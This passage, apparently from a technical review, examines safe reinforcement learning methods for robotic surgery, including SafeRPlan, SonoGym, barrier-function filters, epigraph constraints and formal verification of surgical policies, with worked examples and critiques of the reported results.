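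At each step, the policy moves the drill forwards or backwards, shifts it sideways, turns it or leaves it where it is. A forward step covers 5 mm outside the body, 4 mm in soft tissue, 1 mm in the hard outer layer of bone and 2 mm in the spongy bone inside, plus a random error. Once the tip is in bone, the simulator prevents turning and sideways movement, so the policy must find the right entry point and angle before the drill reaches the bone. After that, it can only decide when to stop or retreat.

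The task is a CMDP with a cost limit of zero. A state is safe if the drill has not broken through the far side of the bone and no part of it, including the shaft, overlaps a nerve or an organ.

The training algorithm, PPO, never sees the limit. It maximises a reward with four terms:

- 1 point for each millimetre of drill inside spongy bone.
- A deduction of 0.01 for each millimetre of damaged muscle.
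- A penalty for entering an unsafe state, equal to 0.4 times the bone reward earned so far.
- A term with a weight of 2 that encourages the drill to back out after a breach.

Even with the penalty, a drill that breaches can still score higher than one that stops safely. A drill that goes 50 mm into spongy bone and breaks through on its last step scores 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 30 points, ignoring the small deduction for muscle, while one that stops safely at 25 mm scores 25.

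The printed formulas are also inconsistent about the sign of the cost. The cost is defined as 0 in a safe state and −1 in an unsafe one, which would turn the entry penalty into a bonus. If the unsafe value were +1, the entry penalty would work, but the recovery term would reward drilling further into the unsafe region. The text makes the intention clear, so this is probably an error in the paper, but anyone rebuilding the task has to correct the signs separately for each term.

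### Predicting the distance to a breach

The filter does most of the work of enforcing the limit. Five small networks each predict how far the drill could advance in its current direction before it reached an unsafe state. Ao and colleagues take the mean prediction m and the spread σ among the five, and force the drill backwards if

$$m-\lambda\sigma<0.$$

A larger λ makes the filter more cautious. If λ is 2 and the networks predict 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 mm, the mean is 5 and the spread is 1.4. The result is 5 − 2 × 1.4 = 2.2, so the filter allows the policy's action. The networks should disagree more on unfamiliar anatomy. If they predict 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mm, the mean is still 5 but the spread is 3.7, so the result is −2.4 and the drill retreats.

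But when the networks agree, the filter has almost no margin. If all five predicted that 1 mm was left, the spread would be zero and the filter would allow a 2 mm step through the wall.

The simulations used five adult body models built from MRI scans, each with five lumbar vertebrae. In one test, Ao and colleagues trained a policy on the same body it later operated on, which corresponds to having a full scan before surgery. In the other, they trained the policy on four bodies and had it operate on the fifth. The table averages the results over the five bodies, with 200 simulated operations on each.

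| Test | Safe operations, no filter | Safe operations, with filter | Depth in spongy bone with filter, compared with expert plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same body as in training | 84.4% | 100% | 91% |
| New body | 58.9% | 95.2% | 66% |

An operation counts as safe here if it includes no unsafe states. The filter made operations on new bodies much safer, but 48 of the 1,000 still included an unsafe state. The paper describes the filter as able to guarantee safe actions, which these results contradict for new patients. Some of the improvement also came from shallow drilling. On the body with the most unusual build, the filter raised the share of safe operations from 24.5% to 100%, but the drill reached less than half the planned depth, where a screw might not hold.

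The journal version appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2025), a review, reports that this version trains the policy with a teacher-student scheme, keeps a distance-based filter, and is safer than methods that match a preoperative plan to the patient. Those results are also from simulation.

Ao and colleagues do not seem to have released SafeRPlan's environment. The preprint has no link to code, and the entry for *Safe Deep RL for Intraoperative Planning of Pedicle Screw Placement* on the website of FAROS, a robotic surgery project, has only the paper and its citation. SonoGym includes a modified version of the method.

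### SonoGym's patients and ultrasound images

*SonoGym* (Ao, Moghani and colleagues, July 2025) is a simulator with three ultrasound tasks. In the first, a robot moves an ultrasound probe to a target position. In the second, it scans the surface of a vertebra. The third, drilling for a pedicle screw, is the only one with a safety cost. The code, patient models and demonstrations are public, and the simulation runs on Nvidia's IsaacLab.

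The ten patient models come from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of CT scans with labelled organs and bones. The target is always the fourth lumbar vertebra. The team planned the screw paths with in-house software, so a user who adds a patient needs another way to plan the path.

SonoGym can simulate ultrasound in two ways. The physics-based method follows sound through the labelled tissues. At a boundary between tissues, the strength of the echo depends on

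$$E\,\cos\Theta\,\left|\frac{Z_2-Z_1}{Z_2+Z_1}\right|,$$

where E is the sound energy that remains at that depth, Θ the angle at which the sound meets the boundary, and Z₁ and Z₂ the acoustic impedances on either side. If the second tissue has four times the impedance of the first, the fraction is 0.6. If it has 1.1 times the impedance, the fraction is only 0.05. Bone therefore shows up as a bright line. It also absorbs much of the sound, so the region behind it is dark, and the policy cannot see the inside of the pedicle it is drilling into.

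The other method uses a neural network that turns a slice of a CT scan into an ultrasound image. Ao and colleagues trained it on matched CT and ultrasound images of seven spine specimens. Its images look more like real ultrasound, although some bone surfaces are unclear and some shadows are too light. It takes about 0.11 seconds to produce 100 images, compared with 0.009 seconds for the physics-based method, so training a PPO policy takes about 10 hours instead of 2. The team trained five of these networks with different random seeds, so a policy can be trained or tested on five different image textures.

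### The drill's actions and the indicator cost

In the drilling task, one robot arm holds the probe above the vertebra and another moves the drill. The policy receives a 3D ultrasound image and the drill's position relative to the probe. The image's resolution is 2 mm in two directions and 10 mm in the third, so each cell is at least as wide as the 2 mm threshold between grades B and C. At every step, the policy can move the drill along all three axes and rotate it around each one. Unlike SafeRPlan, SonoGym doesn't lock the drill's direction in bone.

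The safe space has two parts. Outside the body, the drill may go anywhere. Inside, it has to stay in a narrow cylinder around the planned path. If p_x and p_y are the tip's sideways distances from the path, p_z is its position along the path, with 0 at the target, l is the distance from skin to target, and d is the cylinder's diameter, then

$$\mathcal C_{\text{free}}=\{p_z\le -l\},\qquad \mathcal C_{\text{drill}}=\Big\{\sqrt{p_x^2+p_y^2}\le \tfrac d2,\; -l\le p_z\le 0\Big\}.$$

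All other positions are unsafe. The cost is an indicator function, which is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't:

$$c_t=\mathbb I\,[\,p_t\in\mathcal C_{\text{unsafe}}\,].$$

The distance l is 50 mm. The paper gives no value for d, so take a cylinder 8 mm wide as an example:

- A tip 3 mm off the path in one direction and 4 mm in the other is √(9 + 16) = 5 mm out. The limit is 4 mm, so the cost is 1.
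- A tip 2 mm and 3 mm off the path is 3.6 mm out and has a cost of 0.
- A tip exactly on the path but 1 mm beyond the target has a cost of 1.

This cost is much simpler than SafeRPlan's. It doesn't depend on which tissue the drill has entered, so straying into muscle just under the skin incurs the same cost as entering the spinal canal. It also treats the drill as a point, so a drill 4 mm thick whose centre is 3.5 mm off the path counts as safe, although its edge is 5.5 mm off the path.

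The agent receives a reward for progress towards the entry point on the skin, and then ten times as much per millimetre for progress towards the target. It also receives a reward for turning the drill towards the planned direction. The reward is zero in the unsafe region.

### A filter that stops the drill

SonoGym treats the task as a state-wise constrained problem, with a limit w on the expected cost at every step. Since the cost is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that the drill is in the unsafe region. A network predicts this probability for each proposed action, and the filter blocks the action if

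$$\hat C(s_t,a_t)>w-\delta,$$

where δ is a safety margin. With a limit of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, the drill would stay still whenever the predicted risk exceeded 5%.

SafeRPlan's original filter pulls the drill back, but this one only stops it. A drill that has already left the cylinder may therefore stay outside it, and one that stops early may never finish the operation. On the project page, Ao and colleagues say the filter stops predicted unsafe actions before the drill enters the vertebra.

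The team compared PPO, PPO with this filter, and ACT (the Action Chunking Transformer), an imitation method that learns to predict short sequences of actions from demonstrations. ACT used neither the reward nor the cost. The demonstrations came from a program that knew the exact position of the target and steered first to the entry point and then to the target. To make them more varied, the team also started the drill from a wider range of positions, some of them in the unsafe region.

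Each cell in the table gives the share of safe states and the average sideways and depth errors in millimetres.

| Patient and ultrasound used in testing | PPO | PPO with filter | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient, physics-based images | 99.9% / 2.3 / 16.0 | 100.0% / 2.2 / 13.9 | 65.9% / 5.4 / 2.9 |
| New patient, physics-based images | 88.3% / 5.7 / 20.5 | 89.8% / 8.9 / 27.3 | 65.3% / 18.4 / 14.5 |
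| Familiar patient, images from a familiar network | 93.1% / 5.4 / 12.3 | 95.3% / 5.1 / 11.9 | 86.0% / 5.3 / 1.6 |
| Familiar patient, images from a new network | 93.1% / 6.4 / 26.9 | 96.0% / 4.6 / 27.2 | 80.3% / 6.3 / 1.7 |
| New patient, network-generated images | 52.9% / 27.3 / 12.1 | 60.1% / 17.6 / 11.2 | 72.1% / 20.7 / 15.4 |

Switching to a new image network hardly changed the share of safe states for PPO, with or without the filter. Ao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on several networks could help policies cope with real ultrasound. But all five networks learned from the same seven specimens, so images from a real scanner could differ from the networks' images more than those images differ from one another.

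When the policies were tested on a new patient with physics-based images, the share of safe states fell from 99.9% to 88.3% for PPO and from 100% to 89.8% for PPO with the filter, even though these policies had trained on five other patients. With network-generated images, the results were far worse, and ACT was the safest of the three. The general conclusion that PPO is safer than imitation learning therefore holds only for the easier tests.

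### States are not operations

SonoGym reports the percentage of states that were safe, which doesn't show how many operations were safe throughout. A training episode lasts 600 steps. If the 100 test episodes were equally long, they contained 60,000 states, so a 99.9% safety rate means about 60 were unsafe. Those 60 could all have occurred in one operation or been spread across 60 operations. At 88.3%, about 7,000 states were unsafe, which could mean that a dozen operations were unsafe throughout or that every operation was briefly unsafe. SafeRPlan's preprint reported the percentage of operations with no unsafe states, which is more useful to a surgeon because a single breach can permanently damage a nerve.

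The measure also counts every position outside the body as safe, so a drill that hovered above the skin for the whole episode would score 100%. PPO did not do this, but with and without the filter it ended 11 to 27 mm from the target depth on average, and Ao and colleagues note that its trajectories stop short of the goal. On the new patient with physics-based images, the filtered policy's depth error was 27.3 mm, more than half the distance from skin to target. The filter raised the share of safe states by only 1.5 percentage points there, while the sideways error grew from 5.7 to 8.9 mm.

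By contrast, ACT came within 3 mm of the target depth on the familiar patient, but between 14% and 34% of its states were unsafe. None of the three policies combined a safe path with an accurate depth. Only PPO on the familiar patient with physics-based images had a sideways deviation that matched the 2.3 to 2.4 mm deviation in the cadaver study, but it stopped 14 to 16 mm from the target depth.

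The team also trained PPO with a Lagrangian weight, the standard method for a CMDP. They tried several batch sizes and other settings, but none produced a consistently successful policy. SAC and another imitation method, Diffusion Policy, also failed on the drilling task. A wider search might have found settings that work, but these failures show that a constrained task can be hard to learn even when its cost is clearly defined.

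Ao and colleagues acknowledge that they used few patients and that the anatomy is static. The simulated body doesn't breathe or deform, so a stopped drill stays in place relative to the bone, whereas a real patient's vertebra would keep moving. The network-generated images may also change from one frame to the next in ways that real ones wouldn't. *Ex vivo breach detection using electrical conductivity during robotic pedicle drilling* uses a robot with a conductivity sensor, which could warn of a breach that ultrasound misses, but the simulator gives the policy no equivalent. The team did not test the policies on a real robot. The later version of *SonoGym*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, still reports limits of current methods in clinically relevant settings.

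### A follow-up with a breathing patient

In August 2025, some of the same researchers replaced the learned drilling policy with model predictive control, which uses equations of motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* (Ao, Prajapat and colleagues, 2025), they argue that reinforcement learning often lacks the safety guarantees that surgery needs.

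The new simulation moves the patient's body using breathing motion recorded from a pig and applies random forces to the drill based on measurements from pig experiments. The safety requirements are also closer to clinical ones. The drill must protrude less than 2 mm from the side of the pedicle and must not break through into soft tissue. The controller approximates these requirements with a funnel that is wide outside the body and narrow inside, plus a barrier at the target depth. The chance of meeting them must be at least 99% at every step.

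To achieve this, the controller calculates a region that contains the drill's true position with at least 99% probability and keeps the whole region inside the funnel. If the funnel's wall is 4 mm from the centre and the region extends 1.5 mm in every direction, the planned path must stay within 2.5 mm of the centre. The calculation allows for both random scatter in the ultrasound estimate and a bias that shifts the estimate in one direction. Most earlier methods of this type assume that errors average out to zero.

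The researchers ran each controller 100 times.

| Controller | Grade A | Grade B | Broke through |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| New method with 3.3 ultrasound volumes per second | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Assumes scatter without bias | 34% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Assumes normally distributed errors without bias | 34% | 66% | 4.4% |
| Steers straight for the target | 9% | 79% | 6.5% |

Allowing for bias eliminated the breakthroughs but slightly increased the depth error. A more conservative controller, which treated all errors as worst cases, found no path to the target. Some of the percentages, such as 4.39% for one controller, can't be shares of 100 runs, so they are probably shares of time steps, as in SonoGym. But Ao and colleagues also report that with the new method no run broke through or had a breach of more than 2 mm.

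The share of grade A results is well below the 77% in the cadaver study, although the cadavers had no breathing motion. Comparing the results with SafeRPlan and SonoGym is harder because the researchers did not run either learned policy in the new simulation.

The 99% guarantee assumes that ultrasound errors stay within known bounds. The team estimated those bounds from 100 simulated runs with one human model, whose bones and soft tissue move together as a rigid body. If the errors exceeded those bounds in a real patient, the guarantee would no longer apply.

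## Safety constraints that researchers have added to surgical simulators

SonoGym has a built-in cost for drilling, but the laparoscopic simulators described earlier leave constraints to their users. Researchers have since added several kinds, including some that correct unsafe actions and others that change what the policy is trained to optimise. Two studies also analyse the trained network mathematically. Each approach assumes something about the anatomy or the robot, and protects a patient only as far as that assumption holds.

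### Projecting unsafe actions onto a learned boundary

In *Learn From Safe Experience*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed safe experience reshaping (SER), which first learns the shape of the boundary between permitted and forbidden space. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, SER projects it onto the boundary's tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the boundary at a given point. The policy then trains on the corrected action.

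In its simplest form, the projection removes the part of the movement that points into the forbidden region. If a is the proposed movement and n is a vector of length 1 pointing straight across the boundary, the corrected movement is

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a-(a\cdot n)\,n.$$

Suppose a blade should cut beside a blood vessel, and the policy proposes moving the blade 3 mm along the vessel and 4 mm towards it. The correction removes the 4 mm and keeps the 3 mm. COX-Q, the driving method tested in SMARTS, applies the same subtraction to its exploration, but uses estimated cost instead of a physical boundary.

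Fan and colleagues tested SER on three tasks, including two-dimensional cutting and three-dimensional debridement (removing damaged tissue). They compared it with five other reinforcement learning methods, including reward penalties and primal-dual methods, the family that includes the Lagrangian method. They report that SER violated the constraints less often, succeeded more often and learned faster. Violations can still occur, because training on safe actions makes a policy more likely to choose them but does not prevent it from choosing others.

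Learning the boundary avoids a difficulty with ATACOM, an earlier method that also builds a safe set of actions from tangent planes. Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* explains that ATACOM relies on known robot mechanics and constraints written as formulas. Engineers can write such formulas for joint limits, but none exists for a particular patient's liver.

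When a method learns the boundary, safety depends on the boundary's accuracy. If the learned plane is tilted by 5°, a blade that follows it for 20 mm ends up 1.7 mm inside the forbidden region. Curvature adds a smaller error. A 2 mm step along the tangent inside a hollow with a radius of 20 mm crosses the boundary by about 0.1 mm, so the method has to correct its direction often.

### How a control barrier function limits speed

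A control barrier function limits how quickly a robot may approach danger, as in the earlier example of a car and an obstacle. If b(s) is the function's value in state s, the safe set is

$$\mathcal C=\{s: b(s)\ge 0\},$$

and the controller may only choose actions for which

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge-\gamma\,b(s).$$

The constant γ sets how fast b may fall. On the boundary, where b is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so b cannot fall at all. If the condition always holds, b is never less than its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt). This lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

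Take an instrument tip moving straight towards a forbidden surface. Let b be its distance x from the surface and v its speed. Since x falls at the rate v, the condition becomes v ≤ γx. With γ = 2 per second, the highest permitted speeds are

- 20 mm/s at a distance of 10 mm
- 4 mm/s at a distance of 2 mm

If the policy outputs a speed of 15 mm/s, the filter allows it when the tip is 10 mm away but reduces it to 4 mm/s when the tip is 2 mm away. A tip that starts 10 mm away and always moves at the highest permitted speed is still 1.4 mm away after one second and 0.2 mm away after two.

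This calculation assumes that the controller knows the distance exactly and that the robot moves at the commanded speed. A robust version subtracts the largest expected errors. If the distance may be wrong by 0.5 mm and the speed by 1 mm/s, the limit is

$$v\le 2\,(x-0.5)-1.$$

The permitted speed is then 18 mm/s at a measured distance of 10 mm, 2 mm/s at 2 mm, and zero at 1 mm. If the tip is closer than 1 mm, it must retreat.

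The mathematics also assumes continuous control, whereas a computer sends commands at intervals. At γ = 25, the basic rule permits a speed of 250 mm/s when the robot is 10 mm from the surface. If the robot kept that speed for a tenth of a second, it would travel 25 mm and go through the surface.

### SSP: barriers around no-go zones in SurRoL

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, added no-go zones to four SurRoL tasks. The zones represent structures such as blood vessels and nerves, and each is a sphere or a cylinder. For a sphere with centre c and radius r, the barrier function is

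$$b(x)=\lVert x-c\rVert^2-r^2,$$

where x is the position of the instrument's tip. At each step, SSP finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition. It can therefore steer around a zone, whereas SonoGym's filter can only stop the drill.

To apply the condition, SSP has to predict how the instrument will respond to a command. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to make this prediction, using 100 demonstrations per task. They measured the network's largest errors in predicted position and rate of movement, then tightened the condition to allow for those errors, much as in the robust example above. A second barrier keeps the instrument close to positions and orientations that appear in the demonstrations, because the network's predictions may be poor elsewhere.

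Hu and colleagues added SSP to three kinds of policy: DEX, a reinforcement learning method guided by demonstrations; a diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations; and a conventional path follower, which chooses actions that steadily reduce its distance from a target. They ran each policy with and without SSP on every combination of task and zone shape, 60 times per combination. The table shows averages over the eight combinations. A safe success means completing the task without entering the zone.

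| Policy | Collisions without SSP | Collisions with SSP | Safe success without SSP | Safe success with SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX | 69% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Diffusion policy | 87% | 7% | 10% | 41% |
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 6% | 68% |

With SSP, DEX had no collisions in 480 runs. The other two policies still collided in some settings, at rates of up to 18% for the diffusion policy and 17% for the path follower.

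Hu and colleagues present a theorem that a robot that starts safe will stay safe, so given these collisions, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. The proof assumes that the network's errors never exceed the largest measured error while the instrument stays near the demonstrations, but future errors could be larger.

The diffusion policy collided more often than the path follower, even though prediction errors were at least six times larger with the path follower, so prediction errors alone do not explain the pattern. The gap between commands may have contributed. Hu and colleagues warn that a large γ lets the robot approach so aggressively that it cannot compensate for delays.

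Avoiding the zones also made some tasks harder to complete. Hu and colleagues compared DEX in scenes without zones to DEX with SSP in scenes with zones. Success fell from 94% to 74% for picking up a needle and from 73% to 60% for moving a block between pegs, while reaching for a needle and retrieving gauze were unaffected. Hu and colleagues describe this as no significant drop, which is hard to accept for needle picking.

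One column of their results reports success whether or not the robot entered a zone, so its figures should never be lower than those for safe success. They are lower in three settings with SSP. The column's figures for SSP match those of the same policies without SSP, so they probably do not come from runs with SSP.

The filter prevented most collisions in the experiment, but none of the baseline policies had any information about the zones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the filter works better than training with a penalty or a cost limit.

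SSP also requires the exact shape and position of each zone, and the simulated zones do not move. The error margins account for the robot's motion but not for misplaced zones, so if imaging software put a vessel 3 mm from its true position, SSP would protect the wrong place. Hu and colleagues plan to detect zones from camera images, which would supply the positions but add detection errors. The barriers also apply only to the instrument's tip, so the shaft could still cross a zone. The team tested SSP in simulation and on a physical dVRK.

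### An epigraph constraint for shared control

In haptic shared control, a surgeon and a robot apply forces to the same instrument. A barrier filter needs a hard-to-write model of how the two interact. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) avoids the need for this model by including the constraint in training.

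One task, built in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, simulates moving a surgical instrument before it touches tissue. The instrument must follow a straight line, go around a rigid obstacle and return to the line within 20 seconds. During training, either a second network or a simulated spring and damper takes the surgeon's place.

Two of the three methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, are multi-agent versions of DDPG and PPO. They receive a reward penalty when the instrument comes within 7.5 mm of the obstacle, and a larger one when it overlaps the obstacle. The third method handles safety separately with an epigraph formulation, which solves

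$$\min z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max\{J_{\text{safety}},\;J_{\text{task}}-z\}\le 0.$$

J_task is the penalty for doing the task badly, for example by making slow progress, and z is the upper limit on that penalty. J_safety estimates the worst future value of the safety signal, which is negative when the instrument is more than 0.5 mm from the obstacle and positive when it is closer or overlaps. The constraint on J_safety is state-wise because J_safety depends on the worst moment.

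Suppose a direct route has a task cost of 10 but clips the obstacle, with a worst safety signal of 0.5. A wider route has a task cost of 14 and a worst signal of −0.2.

| Ceiling z | Larger value for the direct route | Larger value for the wide route |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | max(0.5, −2) = 0.5 | max(−0.2, 2) = 2 |
| 14 | max(0.5, −4) = 0.5 | max(−0.2, 0) = 0 |

The wide route becomes acceptable at a ceiling of 14, while the direct route is unacceptable at any ceiling. With an ordinary reward penalty, the direct route would score higher whenever the penalty for clipping the obstacle was less than 4.

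The epigraph formulation also avoids a problem with the Lagrangian method, whose weight on the safety cost can grow without bound as the cost limit approaches zero, magnifying the training updates. The epigraph formulation subtracts z from the task cost instead of multiplying the safety cost by it, so z does not have this effect.

The ceiling, z, must still be chosen correctly. At z = 12 neither route is acceptable, but training would favour the direct route because the larger of its two values is lower than the other route's. When the policy is in use, the controller therefore searches for the smallest z at which the trained networks predict a safety value of −0.05 or less. If the prediction is too optimistic, the controller may choose a ceiling that leads to an unsafe action.

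The table gives results from three tests. The policies in the first two tests were trained with a learned partner, and those in the third were trained with the spring and damper. "Near the line" is the share of time steps within 10 mm of the intended path.

| Test | Method | Distance completed | Near the line | Within 7.5 mm of obstacle | Overlapping obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | MADDPG | 88% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
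| Sphere | rMAPPO | 97% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Sphere | Epigraph | 92% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | MADDPG | 60% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | rMAPPO | 96% | 30% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | Epigraph | 93% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Perforated cone-shaped shell | MADDPG | 58% | 88% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Perforated cone-shaped shell | rMAPPO | 99.6% | 80% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
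| Perforated cone-shaped shell | Epigraph | 99.5% | 36% | 0.3% | 0% |

On the sphere, rMAPPO avoided the obstacle with penalties alone and stayed much closer to the line. The epigraph method had the advantage on the unfamiliar cube and the more complicated shell, where rMAPPO's instrument sometimes passed through the obstacle. MADDPG's instrument never overlapped the obstacle, but two of its three policies stopped about 25 cm from the goal in the shell test, so its high score for staying near the line is misleading.

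None of the policies in the table reached the goal before time ran out. The rMAPPO and epigraph policies came close in the shell test, ending within 11.3 mm of the goal against a target of 10 mm. On the sphere, policies trained with the spring and damper did better, and both methods finished early on average without coming within 7.5 mm of the obstacle.

The small number of runs limits the evidence for safety. The shell test ran three policies per method, for one episode each. Three episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 63%. Zhang and colleagues describe their collision figures as empirical, not as formal guarantees. They also chose which stage of training to test partly by the same score they report, so the scores may somewhat overstate performance.

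The method needs an exact distance to the obstacle at every step, though it does not need a model of the surgeon. The policy receives that distance but not the obstacle's direction, which may make it harder for the policy to adapt to an obstacle with a new shape. Real tissue would also deform, unlike the rigid obstacles here. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a barrier filter to the trained policy if a suitable model of the interaction becomes available. They also ran a small pilot in which two people replaced the simulated partner.

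### Checking a tissue-retraction policy for unsafe decisions

Researchers at the University of Verona applied formal verification to two surgical tasks. This method examines a policy's behavior across whole ranges of inputs at once, including inputs that never came up in test episodes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained to lift fat away from a kidney tumour in the simulator UnityFlexML. Tagliabue, Pore and colleagues had released UnityFlexML as open source with *Soft Tissue Simulation Environment to Learn Manipulation Tasks in Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2020). The safe version of the policy received a penalty of 1 at each step in which the instrument left a permitted workspace or the robot arm touched an organ. Pore and colleagues chose a reward penalty over a cost limit because they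 thought constrained methods restrict exploration too much and often perform poorly.

The researchers then wrote 11 safety properties, such as a rule that the instrument must not move further left when it is at the left edge of the workspace. To check a property, the verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates the lowest and highest scores that the network could give each action. If the unsafe action's highest score is below another action's lowest score, the network will never give the unsafe action the highest score anywhere in that range. If the scores overlap, the verifier divides the range of inputs and tries again.

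Suppose a simplified network takes one input x, between 0 and 1, and gives the unsafe action a score of x and the safe action a score of 1.5 − x.

- Over the whole range, the unsafe score runs from 0 to 1 and the safe score from 0.5 to 1.5. They overlap, so the result is undecided.
- For x between 0 and 0.5, the unsafe score is at most 0.5 and the safe score at least 1. The property holds.
- For x between 0.5 and 1, both scores run from 0.5 to 1, so the verifier divides the range again.
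- Between 0.5 and 0.75 the safe action scores higher, and between 0.75 and 1 the unsafe one does.

The network violates the property in a quarter of the input range, so its violation rate is 25%.

| | PPO without penalty | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 27.0% | 3.1% |
| Violation rate on the side facing the spine | 91.4% | 24.4% |
| Average tumour exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

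The penalty reduced violations with almost no effect on the task. The violation rate averaged 3.1%, but it was 24.4% in the direction of the spinal column, where a mistake could do serious harm. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some properties matter more than others and suggest weighting them differently.

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That is true only if the instrument is equally likely to be anywhere in the input range. If 3% of the range is unsafe but the instrument spends half its time there, violations will be far more common than 3%. To address this, they recorded the states that the safe policy visited in 1,000 episodes and found that it rarely visited those that cause violations. This is reassuring for the scene they simulated, but it is test evidence rather than a mathematical guarantee.

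Another experiment shows the danger of leaving a hazard out of the training penalties. Pore and colleagues trained a policy with penalties for only the first few workspace limits. The policy fully satisfied those limits but violated one of the omitted limits across the entire tested range.

### Three safe colonoscopy policies out of 300

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) combines verification with a true cost limit. The simulator uses SOFA to model the soft colon wall and the Unity game engine to render images. The endoscope's tip is a capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide that moves forward at 3 mm/s. The policy can turn it up, down, left or right, or keep its direction.

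Corsi and colleagues divide the camera image into a four-by-four grid and give the policy only the average brightness of each square. With only 16 inputs, verification is much quicker than with the full image.

The researchers compared ordinary PPO with the Lagrangian version. Each step in which the capsule touches the colon wall adds 1 to the cost. They set a loose limit of 500 per episode to improve safety without reducing performance too much. Both versions also had a small reward penalty for contact. The Lagrangian version brought the average cost below the limit after about 300 training episodes, while the cost of ordinary PPO stayed above it. Both reached the end of all four simulated colons in every test.

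A cost limit on average contact does not determine what the policy will do for a particular image, so Corsi and colleagues defined four properties that each policy should satisfy. The properties are based on brightness, because the wall looks bright when the camera is close to it. For example, if the squares along the top edge of the image are bright and the rest are dark, the policy must not steer upwards. The verification program VeriNet searched for any image that would make a policy violate each property. The researchers selected the best 300 policies from 5,000 training runs and reported verification results for 300 policies of each type.

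| Rule that the policy must follow | PPO policies that can break it | Lagrangian PPO policies that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up towards a bright wall | 300 | 221 |
| Do not steer down towards a bright wall | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left towards a bright wall | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right towards a bright wall | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that never break any rule** | **0** | **3** |

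The constrained policies did better on every rule, though only slightly when the wall was on the right. They had been selected for reaching the end with few collisions, but 99% of them could still break at least one rule. Changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 made one ordinary PPO policy switch from a safe action to an unsafe one, an error that normal test runs could easily miss.

Corsi and colleagues call the three remaining policies completely safe, but this means only that they follow the four rules. Each rule covers images in which one edge has a brightness of 0.8 to 1 and the other squares are at 0.6 or below. No rule applies if the wall fills half the view or the edge has a brightness of 0.7. The capsule also keeps moving forward whatever the policy chooses, so it can touch the wall even when the policy breaks no rule.

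The rules assume that brightness indicates distance, but a wet surface might look bright from further away, and dark fluid could hide a nearby wall. Corsi and colleagues plan tests with different lighting, fluids, polyps and a moving colon. A new camera or light source would probably require new brightness thresholds and another round of verification.

### Repeating the experiments

An open simulator doesn't make a constrained experiment repeatable unless the researchers also release the constraint. Only the tissue-retraction paper links to code.

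| Study | Simulator | Constrained version released? |
|---|---|---|
| SER | Not established | Not established |
| SSP | SurRoL, public code | No link in the paper |
| Haptic shared control | Custom task in Isaac Lab | No link in the paper |
| Tissue retraction | UnityFlexML, open source | The paper links to a GitHub repository |
| Colonoscopy | Custom scene in SOFA and Unity | No link in the paper |

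Even the tissue-retraction experiment may be hard to repeat, because UnityFlexML's physics engine has been discontinued. SSP's zones would be easier to rebuild, since the paper gives their formulas and SurRoL is public. But another group would need to match the zones' sizes and positions, because a zone between the instrument and the needle makes the task much harder than one off to the side.

The colonoscopy cost function takes a line or two of code, but its limit of 500 depends on the simulator's time step. If a rebuilt version ran twice as many steps per second, the same scrape along the wall would add twice the cost, and a policy that met the limit in the original could exceed it in the rebuilt version.

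## Tests beyond simulation, on vehicles and surgical robots

Nearly all the results so far came from simulation. A policy that stays within a safety limit in simulation may exceed it on hardware, because real tyres slip, cables stretch and cameras miss things. Most physical tests measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it stays within safety limits.

### Levels of physical evidence

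Physical tests differ in how close they come to real use.

| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hardware | A model car on an indoor course | A robot arm that moves through air or handles needles and gauze |
| Test track or phantom | A full-size car on a closed or quiet road, with a safety driver | An artificial organ |
| Animal tissue | No counterpart | Tissue removed from an animal (ex vivo) or a live, anaesthetised animal (in vivo) |
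| Around people or patients | Ordinary traffic | Operations on patients |

Tests on unfamiliar simulated conditions, such as SonoGym's unseen patient or MetaDrive's recorded Waymo scenes, fall below all four levels because the physics is still simulated.

A skill transfers from simulation if the robot still completes its task on hardware. To show that a safety constraint also transfers, researchers have to measure the constrained quantity on hardware, such as the distance to an obstacle or the force on tissue, and compare it with the limit. For example, a robot arm may pick up a needle in nine of ten attempts but press too hard on the tissue underneath in every attempt.

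Small numbers of trials also can't rule out rare violations. If n independent trials contain no violation, the true violation rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 10 trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the proportion of trials with a violation is 26%, and after 20 it is 14%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one trial in 1,000 contains a violation takes about 3,000 trials without one.

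### Model cars

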